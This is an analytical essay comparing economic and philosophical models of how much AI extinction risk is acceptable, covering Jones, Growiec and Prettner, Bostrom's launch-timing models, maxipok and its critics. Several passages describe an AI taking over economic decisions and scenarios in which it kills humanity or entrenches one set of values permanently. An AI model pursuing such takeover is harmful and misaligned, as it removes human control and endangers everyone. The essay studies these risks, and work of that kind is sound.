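Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, reach much lower limits on acceptable risk in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They argue that explosive growth would require AI to take over the main decisions in the economy, because slow human decision-makers would hold growth back. In their model's main example, a planner chooses between growth of 1.75% a year without a takeover and 30% a year with one.

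A takeover could lead to extinction in several ways. The AI might have goals that don't involve humans, and everyone would die at once. It might provide most of what people want but leave out something they need to live, such as oxygen, or add something that turns out to be lethal. It might begin with good goals and fail to correct them as rapid growth created new dangers. It might also stop working after people had lost the ability to run the economy without it. Jones's one-time risk does not cover disasters that arrive decades later.

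Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ of 1.5, which they consider realistic, and discount future utility by 3% a year. With these values, their planner would accept an immediate risk of extinction only if it was below 0.28%, and certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly risk kept rising as people grew richer, the planner would never build the AI.

At the same γ of 1.5, Jones's one-time model gives a cut-off of about 10%, so caution about risk alone doesn't explain the 0.28%. Most of the difference comes from how the two models value being alive. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption is at subsistence level, and their published cut-offs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. (This would make sense if they measured consumption in dollars a year and put subsistence at one dollar.) A year of life is then worth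 about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. In their model, utility is already at 99.5% of its maximum, so even a perfect AI could add almost nothing. If a year of life were worth six years of consumption, their formula would give a cut-off of about 16%.

They also calculate the share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the risk. With logarithmic utility and a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the share is 87.5%. This is the most the planner would give up for a guarantee that nobody can offer, so it doesn't show how much to spend on research that might fail.

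Their claim that even LeCun's estimate would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption is weaker still. The calculation uses a risk of about 2%, which applies only if a takeover has already happened. It combines a 1% chance that the AI has the wrong goals with a further 1% chance that it goes wrong later. In their own illustration of LeCun's view, the overall risk is around 0.01%, mainly because a takeover is so unlikely.

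### What discounting does

A discount rate of 3% gives a year of life a century from now about 5% of the weight of a year of life today. A lower rate gives the future more weight. In Growiec and Prettner's results for 30% growth, whether this makes the planner more cautious depends on the danger and on the utility curve.

| Discount rate | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction (γ = 1.5) | Highest acceptable immediate risk (γ = 1.5) | Highest acceptable immediate risk (logarithmic utility) |
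|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3,567 years | 0.08% | 88% |
| 1% | 613 years | 0.22% | 69% |
| 3% | 196 years | 0.28% | 45% |
| 5% | 118 years | 0.28% | 34% |

A planner with a lower discount rate always insists on a later date for certain extinction. At 3%, the years after year 196 carry 0.28% of the total weight, so certain extinction in that year is about as bad as a 0.28% risk of extinction now. A planner who discounts at 1% gives those later years far more weight.

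For an immediate risk, patience has opposite effects under the two utility curves. With logarithmic utility, the gap between life with AI and life without it keeps growing for as long as the economy does, so a more patient planner sees a larger benefit and accepts a larger risk. When γ is 1.5, utility has a ceiling, and ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to it anyway. AI only gets them there sooner, so a more patient planner has less reason to risk extinction.

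Jones finds a similar reversal when AI extends life. In his singularity case with γ at 2, sharply reducing the discount rate lowers the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1% if the death rate stays the same. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%. Births continue at the old rate in his model, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently, and a planner who hardly discounts the future gives those extra people enormous weight. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations may therefore still accept a very high risk of extinction.

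### One planner for eight billion people

A model with a single planner leaves out disagreements among the people who would bear the risk. With γ at 2 and growth of 10%, someone with average American consumption would want the AI switched on if the yearly risk was below 1.7%. Someone consuming half as much would accept up to 4%, and someone consuming twice as much only 0.8%. They all have the same utility curve, but their limits differ because poorer people gain more from growth.

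Jones discussed such differences in a 2024 article from Stanford's business school, which his research institute, SIEPR, republished as *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* He suggested that poorer countries might accept more risk than rich ones, and that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. The curve above implies that rich entrepreneurs should be among the most cautious people. If they aren't, extra consumption must lose value more slowly for them, or they must want something the model leaves out, such as fame or power. Growiec and Prettner worry that a few political leaders and chief executives will in practice make the choice for everyone.

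The planner also treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the cut-offs.

A commenter on the forum post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* objected that the model ignores the vast future that extinction would destroy, and so greatly overvalues risky options. This is only partly fair, since Jones does test lower discounting. But his main results depend on the discount rate minus the birth rate, which he sets at 1%. That could describe either a planner who counts future people and discounts at 2% with a 1% birth rate, or one who ignores everyone not yet born and discounts at 1%. The cut-offs are the same either way, so they can't be used to judge how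 much future generations matter.

Jones assumes that AI would raise growth to 10% a year, a figure he chose to give AI the benefit of the doubt. American incomes per head have grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. If AI raised growth only to 4%, the cut-off in his one-time model would fall from around 35% to about 12% with logarithmic utility, and from 4.9% to 2.5% when γ is 2. Jones also leaves out the option of delaying AI while researchers make it safer, which could be better than either adopting it now or giving it up.

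The utility curve is the hardest assumption to check. Economists infer γ from ordinary decisions, such as how much people save, but nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold rise in consumption. The formula assumes γ stays the same at every level of wealth. For a doubling of consumption, logarithmic utility and a γ of 2 give similar results, 6.7 and 6.5, but for a 55-fold rise they give 10 and almost 7. Growiec and Prettner add that their formula uses one number both for people's willingness to shift consumption over time and for humanity's willingness to risk extinction, which they call "uncharted territory".

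These problems make it unwise to use any of the cut-offs as a safety standard, and Jones cautioned, in the article that SIEPR republished, that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. The models are more useful for finding out why someone tolerates a given risk. C, the invented person who would accept a 30% chance of extinction, might value extra wealth almost logarithmically and expect AI to bring 10% growth. Or C might think that each extra dollar soon adds little to well-being but expect AI to double the human lifespan. If researchers found that AI could do little to extend life, C should lower the limit from about 30% to 5% in the second case but would have no reason to change it in the first.

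## Weighing longer lives against extinction

In Jones's growth models, longer life justifies far more risk than extra wealth does. Longer life is also central to Nick Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist, and asks what launch date would serve them best. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may exist in the future, for later work.

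### Roulette or surgery

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die on the operating table, but without the operation they will probably die within months. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which opponents of building superintelligence sometimes use, because a roulette player would have been safe if they had left the gun alone. People now alive are not safe without superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. Superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

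The comparison with heart surgery is incomplete because a patient's children survive a failed operation, while a failed AI launch would kill them too and prevent any later generations. Bostrom's models count the years that living children would lose, but not the lives of anyone born later.

### Launch now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the same as a healthy 20-year-old's in a rich country. At that risk, a person would live about 1,400 more years on average.

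If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, and so p < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

This is the break-even formula with value measured in years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 66.7%.

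Bostrom told critics online that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model. Under its assumptions, the model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%. He also writes in his paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

A footnote in the paper allows the model's p to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. An AI that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everybody. Most people would find the first option monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity continuing should prefer it to the second, because about 240 million people would be certain to survive. Bostrom answered that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave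 its winners and losers with very unequal lives. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out because it calculates only life expectancy.

### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. The calculation assumes that this research lowers p by a proportion r each year, and that a proportion m of the population dies each year from other causes. A successful launch has a value of 1 for each person who is alive at the time. The calculation ignores the few years before the launch because they matter little compared with the 1,400 years after it.

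Launching now is worth 1 − p. Waiting a year is worth (1 − m) × (1 − p + rp), because fewer people will be alive but the launch is more likely to succeed. Multiplying this out and dropping the tiny term m × r × p, waiting is better when

rp > m(1 − p), or r × p/(1 − p) > m.

The left-hand side is the proportional rise in the chance of success from one more year of research. The right-hand side is the share of people who will die during that year.

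With 40 years of life expectancy, m is 1/40, or 2.5%. Suppose r is 10%. When p is 50%, another year raises the chance of success by 10%, which is well above m, so waiting is worthwhile. When p has fallen to 20%, another year raises the chance of success by 10% × 0.2/0.8, or 2.5%. That only matches the loss from deaths, so waiting is no longer worthwhile.

At that rate of progress, the risk takes about 8.7 years to fall from 50% to 20%. Bostrom gets 9.4 years because his exact formula, which includes the years before launch and treats safety progress as continuous, puts the cut-off at 18.6%. The table's cut-offs use his formula, and its delays come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

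| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which waiting stops paying | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the published table gives 14.3 years, apparently by mistake. The formula gives about 31.)

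The best delay is short when progress is fast, because research soon removes most of the danger. It is often short when progress is slow too, because waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. At 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch a system with a two-in-three chance of killing everyone. Anyone who finds this absurd has to reject one of the model's assumptions, most likely the decision to count only people already alive.

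Under this rule, people who agree on every fact could also want different dates. If r is 10%, a seriously ill person with a 10% chance of dying this year should stop waiting once p falls to 50%. A healthy 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying this year should wait until p falls to about 0.7%, although that limit will rise with age.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then adds assumptions one at a time. The table shows a case where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The middle column gives the break-even risks that his formulas imply.

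| Assumptions, each added to the ones above | Break-even risk if the choice is now or never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Extra life has diminishing value | 61% | 8.4 years |

Discounting lowers the 97% figure the most. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice the current one. Discounting matters more when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting raises the best delay from nothing to 29 years. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can favour an earlier launch, since impatient people want the better life to start soon.

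Diminishing value means that ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He bases his curve on studies of how people value years of life, and it has the value of extra years falling fairly slowly. A person with this curve would accept the coin flip if winning brought about 2.6 times as much life, measured in discounted and quality-adjusted years. Someone who required ten times as much would have a break-even risk of about 32% instead of 61%. We can't tell from these studies which person is more typical, because nobody has offered people centuries of extra life.

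Some ethical theories give extra weight to people who are worse off. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a gamble, and many have less time to wait for better odds, so giving them priority favours an earlier launch. Bostrom argues this but doesn't calculate how much earlier. Someone who thinks seventy years make a full life would lean towards a later launch, because launching puts at risk young people who have not yet lived that long.

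Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view, partly because old people want to go on living. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is decent evidence that the very old value more life, but it also suggests that these patients thought a year in excellent health was worth at most about 9% more than a year in their present condition. That counts somewhat against the assumption that life after the launch would be twice as good, though Bostrom could reply that superintelligence would improve much more than health.

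### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. He doesn't distinguish precisely between AGI and superintelligence. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that.

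If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists and launch after 6.3 years, with a remaining risk of about 20%. If people could also speed up development, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately, pause for the same 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 26%, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would accept six more percentage points of extinction risk to avoid a five-year wait in which about 12% of the population would die.

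This advice depends on the burst of progress after AGI arrives, and he assumes the rates of progress. If research went no faster with the real system than without it, this reason to hurry would disappear. The strategy also needs someone able and willing to stop at the critical moment. If a developer hurried to AGI in order to pause there, and then found a rival close behind, it might not pause.

Bostrom also considers replacing a fixed launch date with a policy of testing the system and launching when the results are good enough. In one of his scenarios, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% and doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years. In another, it shortens the pause by two years and slightly raises the risk. He notes that tests help only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

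### Whether delay lowers the risk

All these delays depend on r being positive, meaning that waiting makes the launch safer. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Work might move to less careful developers or into military programs. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A short moratorium might also become a permanent ban. If a pause raised p, it would never be justified under the waiting rule, however dangerous the system was. But Bostrom gives no probability for any of the fourteen, so the list shows that r could be negative, not that it probably is.

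The effect also depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He adds that any current lead is a few months. A government or an international agreement could impose a longer pause, but with a greater danger that it would last too long or push work into secret programs.

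Even a pause that makes AI safer might not make humanity safer overall. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* points out that superintelligence could reduce most other threats, so delaying it leaves people exposed for longer to dangers such as synthetic biology. Delay tends to lower the total risk of existential catastrophe if the risk from AI is large compared with the other risks combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is small.

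The waiting rule applies to this version of the problem if m is the yearly chance of extinction from other causes instead of ordinary mortality. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 0.3%. With r at 10%, waiting would be worthwhile until p fell to about 3%, whereas the existing people in Bostrom's analysis would stop waiting at about 20%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk, so sharing safety techniques with them might not always reduce the danger. Presumably, making a system somewhat safer could lead them to launch it when a more public-spirited developer would still wait.

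### Children, winners and other cures

Many people would give up years of their own lives to protect their children. Bostrom replies that people also love their parents, who would gain from an early launch, so these concerns may roughly cancel out. That may be true of living relatives, but his models give no weight to future grandchildren or to a wish that humanity should continue.

Even a modest concern for later generations makes a large difference to the risk someone would accept. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, launching after nine years maximises life expectancy, at a risk of about 19%. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that life expectancy for the sake of later generations could wait about 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

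Replying to critics online, Bostrom said that he wouldn't call the person-affecting view correct or endorse it all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He also argued that governments act mainly for their existing citizens. Their budgets largely support this, but a government can spend very little on people who will live in the year 3000 and still care a great deal whether anyone is alive then.

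The models also give everyone the longer life. If only one person in ten received it and the rest kept their 40 years, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the now-or-never break-even risk would still be 77%. For the other nine in ten, the break-even risk would be zero, because they would face the danger and gain nothing. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but treats who benefits as outside the paper's scope. Some critics fear a worse outcome, in which whoever controls superintelligence keeps everyone else in permanent servitude. If that life were worse than death, it would need a negative value, but the lowest value in these models is zero.

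Another objection is that people might live much longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine halved yearly mortality, the cut-off in the waiting rule would fall from 20% to about 11%. Bostrom tests a more extreme case, in which AGI already exists, the risk starts at 50%, and yearly mortality drops to that of a healthy 20-year-old before any launch. The best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discount the future by 1.5% instead of 3%. Critics complain that he never estimates how likely such medical progress is, so his main results in effect treat it as impossible. He replied that progress on ageing has been slow, and agreed that faster progress would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. Jones's case for concentrating on narrow medical AI supports the same conclusion.

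### Whether the patient agreed to the operation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the apparent enthusiasm for speed in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent", though he counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his own thinking about AI. He doubts that the paper's models describe what people want. He expects that an average person would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom cites a survey on this, and people might answer differently if they were 80 or seriously ill.

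Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He predicted that Bostrom would disown any reckless policy by saying that he had only worked out what one view implies. Bostrom did say roughly this to other critics. In Bostrom's defence, the paper's subtitle and abstract both limit its scope to existing people, and philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold. Häggström still has a point about the wording. Bostrom states flatly in the abstract that developing superintelligence is "not like playing Russian roulette", which is far from obvious to someone who cares about future generations. In one version of the paper, he also calls it "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, while in another he calls it "plausible".

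Häggström's most serious objection is about consent, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. A surgeon may perform a heart operation with a high risk of death because the patient has agreed to it. In Bostrom's models, a planner picks the date for everyone, including healthy 20-year-olds, who should want to wait much longer. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity because that would amount to a ban. A majority could still impose the risk on billions of people who had voted against it, so his proposal would answer only part of the objection.

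## Maxipok: maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

Bostrom's 2026 models give no weight to people born after a launch, but his best-known earlier argument depends almost entirely on them. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) he proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is for people pursuing the impartial good, who give everyone's interests equal weight, including those of people not yet born. It doesn't cover what someone owes their family or employer.

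The rule rests on three claims: the future could contain vastly more value than the present, an existential catastrophe would eliminate most of that value, and nothing else people do now would change the future's value nearly as much. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and K the average value of the future if people avoid it. The expected value of the future is roughly P × K. If no available choice has much effect on K, the best choice is the one with the highest P.

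### Ten million years for one percentage point

The case for a vast future rests on the number of stars people could settle. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars, and assumed that 10 billion people could live around each one, or 10²³ people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling those stars prevents more than 10 trillion possible lives. When he assumed that computers could run human minds, the figure rose to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

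Bostrom concluded from this that a utilitarian who wants to maximise total well-being should put reducing existential risk ahead of developing technology quickly, even though the argument seems to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can probably speed up or delay technology only by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable, raising the probability of getting that future by one percentage point is worth 1% of a billion years, or 10 million years. For such a utilitarian, Bostrom concluded, one percentage point less existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

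On the same assumptions, ten years is a hundred-millionth of the future, so a ten-year pause in AI would be worthwhile if it lowered total existential risk by more than 1 in 100 million. A risk of that size amounts to 80 expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. At today's rate, about 620 million people would die during the pause, and superintelligence might have saved many of them.

### What a follower should do about AI

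A follower of maxipok picks the option with the lowest total chance of existential catastrophe, with no fixed limit on how much risk is tolerable. They should launch a system with a 40% risk if every alternative carries 41%, and refuse one with a 0.1% risk if waiting would bring the total down to 0.05%.

The total includes the other risks that superintelligence might reduce, which Bostrom expects to grow as other powerful technologies appear. Two people who accept maxipok and the same estimates of AI risk can therefore disagree about a pause. Suppose launching now carries a 10% risk, a ten-year pause for safety research would cut it to 6%, and a successful launch would remove all other existential risks. Dana thinks those other risks come to 0.1% a year. She puts the total risk of waiting at 1 − 0.999¹⁰ × 0.94, or 6.9%, so she supports the pause. Eli thinks they come to 0.5% a year, which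 makes the total 10.6%, so he opposes it.

A follower of maxipok might even want to speed up. Bostrom cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which humanity is advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth shortens this dangerous phase and can improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raises near-term risk.

If most of humanity's potential depends on superintelligence, permanently banning it would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably, because the loss of potential would be permanent and drastic. Few people seem to want a permanent ban. Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky propose a global ban of unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

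### Why Bostrom's 2026 answer is different

If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's 2026 model is after about nine years, when the risk is about 19%. A maxipok follower who puts other existential risks at 0.3% a year should wait about 27 years, until the risk from AI is about 3%. Waiting the extra 18 years raises humanity's chance of a long future from about 79% to 90%, after allowing for the other risks. But about half of the people alive at the start would die before the launch. Their deaths are the main drawback of delay in Bostrom's model, but a maxipok follower considers this loss tiny compared with the value of the long future.

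The two answers use the same facts about AI and differ only in whose interests count. Bostrom anticipated this in 2003, when he wrote that a total utilitarian should always put safety before speed, whereas someone with a person-affecting view must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age. The 2026 paper therefore works out a possibility he had described, and doesn't show that he has abandoned maxipok. In the introduction to the online version, Bostrom said that the impersonal analysis he had put off "might never get done".

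### Futures between excellent and worthless

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject the claim that only existential catastrophe makes a large difference to the future. Their main example is a world where small terrorist groups could kill everyone with bioweapons. Governments can cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero by forming a strong world government. But this would permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the whole future 5% less valuable.

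If the undamaged future is worth 100, not forming the world government has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 = 99, while forming it has a value of 95. Someone who follows maxipok still has to form it. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the argument, calls this "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of any choice into two parts. If P₀ and K₀ are the values of P and K when people do nothing, the change in expected value is

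(P − P₀) × K₀ + P × (K − K₀).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, here 0.01 × 100 = 1. The second is the change in how good the future is without a catastrophe, 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The total is a loss of 4.

The example works because the risk is small. If bioweapons carried a 10% risk of extinction, doing without the world government would be worth 90, and following maxipok would lead to the better option. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 10% should therefore worry less about this objection than someone who puts it at 1%, at least when judging policies that would remove most of the risk.

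Bostrom has accepted that existential risk is a less useful concept if likely futures vary continuously from bad to good. He defends the concept partly by arguing that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best path over time. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would probably go on to achieve 90%. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the view that nearly all futures are either close to worthless or extremely good.

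One reason to expect such convergence is that very rich people run out of selfish things to buy. If they have even a weak wish to do good, they might spend most of a cosmic fortune on it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that some selfish wishes have no natural end. Someone might want to hoard star systems, and people might compete forever to be the richest. Those who want to do good could be wrong about what is good and build endless temples to their god. An immortal dictator could refuse to listen to moral arguments for fear of being convinced.

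Dichotomy might also hold if value had an upper limit that most decent futures would nearly reach. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a hundred billion happy, free people living on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. Few people would give this up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction, so it seems to have much of the value of the best possible future. But badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell ten times as large seems roughly ten times as bad. If value has a low upper limit but no lower limit, a minuscule chance of an enormous hell would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone with this view might have to promote extinction, which defenders of maxipok don't want to do.

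The remaining argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources might be a thousand times better than almost any other, which would make those others nearly worthless in comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they point out that several groups could divide the resources. If the group with the best values controlled 30% of the stars, the future would have about 30% of its possible value.

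A defender of Maxipok might say that such differences will fade, while extinction is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi think this century is at least as likely to bring permanent values or institutions as extinction. AGI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because they could copy themselves, store backups and check that their goals had not changed. MacAskill and Assadi would therefore judge a pause partly by whether it gave people time to think before making irreversible decisions. Maxipok counts that benefit only if it makes existential catastrophe less likely.

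The objection succeeds against maxipok as a strict rule, but Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, and MacAskill and Assadi agree that reducing existential risk is important. Bostrom's definition also covers the worst of their cases, since a permanent global tyranny could be an existential catastrophe. The definition leaves out smaller losses, and "drastic" is too vague to settle whether losing 30% of the future's value is one of them. A defender can add that it is much easier to see that extinction would be bad than to work out which constitution would make the next billion years 5% better.

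### If the danger never ends

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, questions how much value people would save by surviving this century. In Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023), the simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

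Suppose people could remove this century's risk but not any later risk. If r is 20%, they gain 20 percentage points in their chance of a future worth five centuries, including this one. If r is 0.1%, they gain 0.1 percentage points in their chance of a future worth 1,000 centuries. Either gain is worth one century. In this model, no action that affects only this century's risk can be worth more than that, however dangerous the century is.

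By the same formula, if r is 20%, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01/0.2 of a century, or five years. Bostrom valued the same reduction at over 10 million years. The figures differ so much because survivors in Thorstad's model face another 20% risk in every later century, so they have only about an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years.

Making later centuries more valuable doesn't close the gap. In the simple model, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 0.1 centuries. It is worth 4.5 centuries if the value of each century grows with the square of time, and 60.5 if it grows with the cube, as it might if settlers spread through space in every direction. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only about 0.56 centuries.

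A more promising reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table shows how much cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would be worth under this hypothesis, measured in centuries of human life at today's value.

| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
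|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

(In his discussion of these figures, Thorstad gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula gives 16.)

Reducing existential risk is very valuable only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. The headline of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) is easy to misread because the optimism has to be about later centuries. If the danger ends after this century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is more valuable when that risk is higher.

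Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting safety. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but an AI that had taken over the Earth could probably deal with a few colonists on Mars. Richer societies might spend more on safety, as they do in Aschenbrenner's model, but each country would prefer to leave the expense to others. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He reasonably says the question is too complicated for one paper, but omitting it leaves his argument incomplete on the point that matters most for AI. Anyone who relies on this possibility also has to address MacAskill and Assadi's worry, because an entity powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could also make one set of values permanent.

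Someone can follow maxipok without being confident that the danger will end. Giving the best case in the table a 10% probability adds 16 centuries of expected value from that case alone. Thorstad's argument is strongest against people who are nearly certain that high risk will continue.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

Multiplying a low probability by a huge value can also lead to absurd results, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If 10²³ people live at a time for a billion years, and each lives for a century, 10³⁰ people will live in total. Raising the probability of that future by 1 in 10²⁰ is worth 10 billion expected lives, which is more than the number of people now alive. Someone who simply maximises expected value should be willing to sacrifice half the world's population for that increase.

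A ceiling on value would solve this problem, because a small enough chance of a limited good is never worth a large, certain sacrifice. But the value of saving humanity would then depend on how much good already exists elsewhere. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that the lives of ancient people or aliens should affect what is best to do today.

Fanaticism is a much weaker objection when the risk is 10%. Reducing it to 9% would prevent 80 million expected deaths among people now alive, which is enough to justify a large effort without counting future lives in other galaxies. People don't consider it fanatical to insure a home against fire, even though the chance of a fire is much lower than 10%.

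But an action's value depends on how much it changes the risk, which can be very little even when the risk is large. A treaty might lower a 10% risk by several points, while one donor might lower it by one in a trillion. Thorstad points out that in his simple model, a reduction of that size is worth a trillionth of a century of human life, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good. Justifying the donation by its effect on extinction probably requires appealing to the vast future again.

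The problem also arises again at the end of a long pause. Suppose the risk from AI has fallen to one in a million, and waiting another ten years would reduce it by a tenth. If other existential risks were negligible, someone using Bostrom's 2003 arithmetic should still wait the ten years, even though hundreds of millions of people would die in the meantime.

### Who has to count

Thorstad opens with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. If only existing people count, killing everyone is barely worse, with 8 billion deaths instead of 7.92 billion. Parfit thought it would be many times worse, and people who agree with him cite all the future lives that would never happen. The argument for maxipok depends on counting those lives as a loss.

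Many people who don't accept that still want humanity to survive, some because they want to go on living or want their children to. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, for them, extinction would cut off about 40 years of each existing person's life if nobody could expect to live much longer than people do today. Preventing it would then be very important, but comparable to fighting poverty, hunger and disease. If superintelligence could greatly extend their lives, the same people would have a reason to launch it while the risk was still substantial.

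Other people would hate to see every culture and shared project come to an end. This concern is closer to the impersonal view, but it doesn't require counting every possible life. Someone could want humanity to last another ten thousand years and not care much about the rest of the billion years.

A defender of maxipok might reply that almost everyone thinks it wrong to leave a poisoned planet to people who haven't been born. But those people will exist and suffer from the poison, whereas extinction would prevent future people from existing. Couples who decide against a third child rarely think they have deprived that child of anything. This doesn't refute the impersonal view, which has serious defenders, but those defenders need an argument beyond the wish to survive.

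People can also give some weight to both views. Bostrom suggests treating the person-affecting view as a "caucus" in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories share influence over a decision. In the example with a starting risk of 50%, someone who did this would presumably want to launch between the ninth year and the 27th, depending on how much weight they gave to people who might never exist.

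## Precautionary rules

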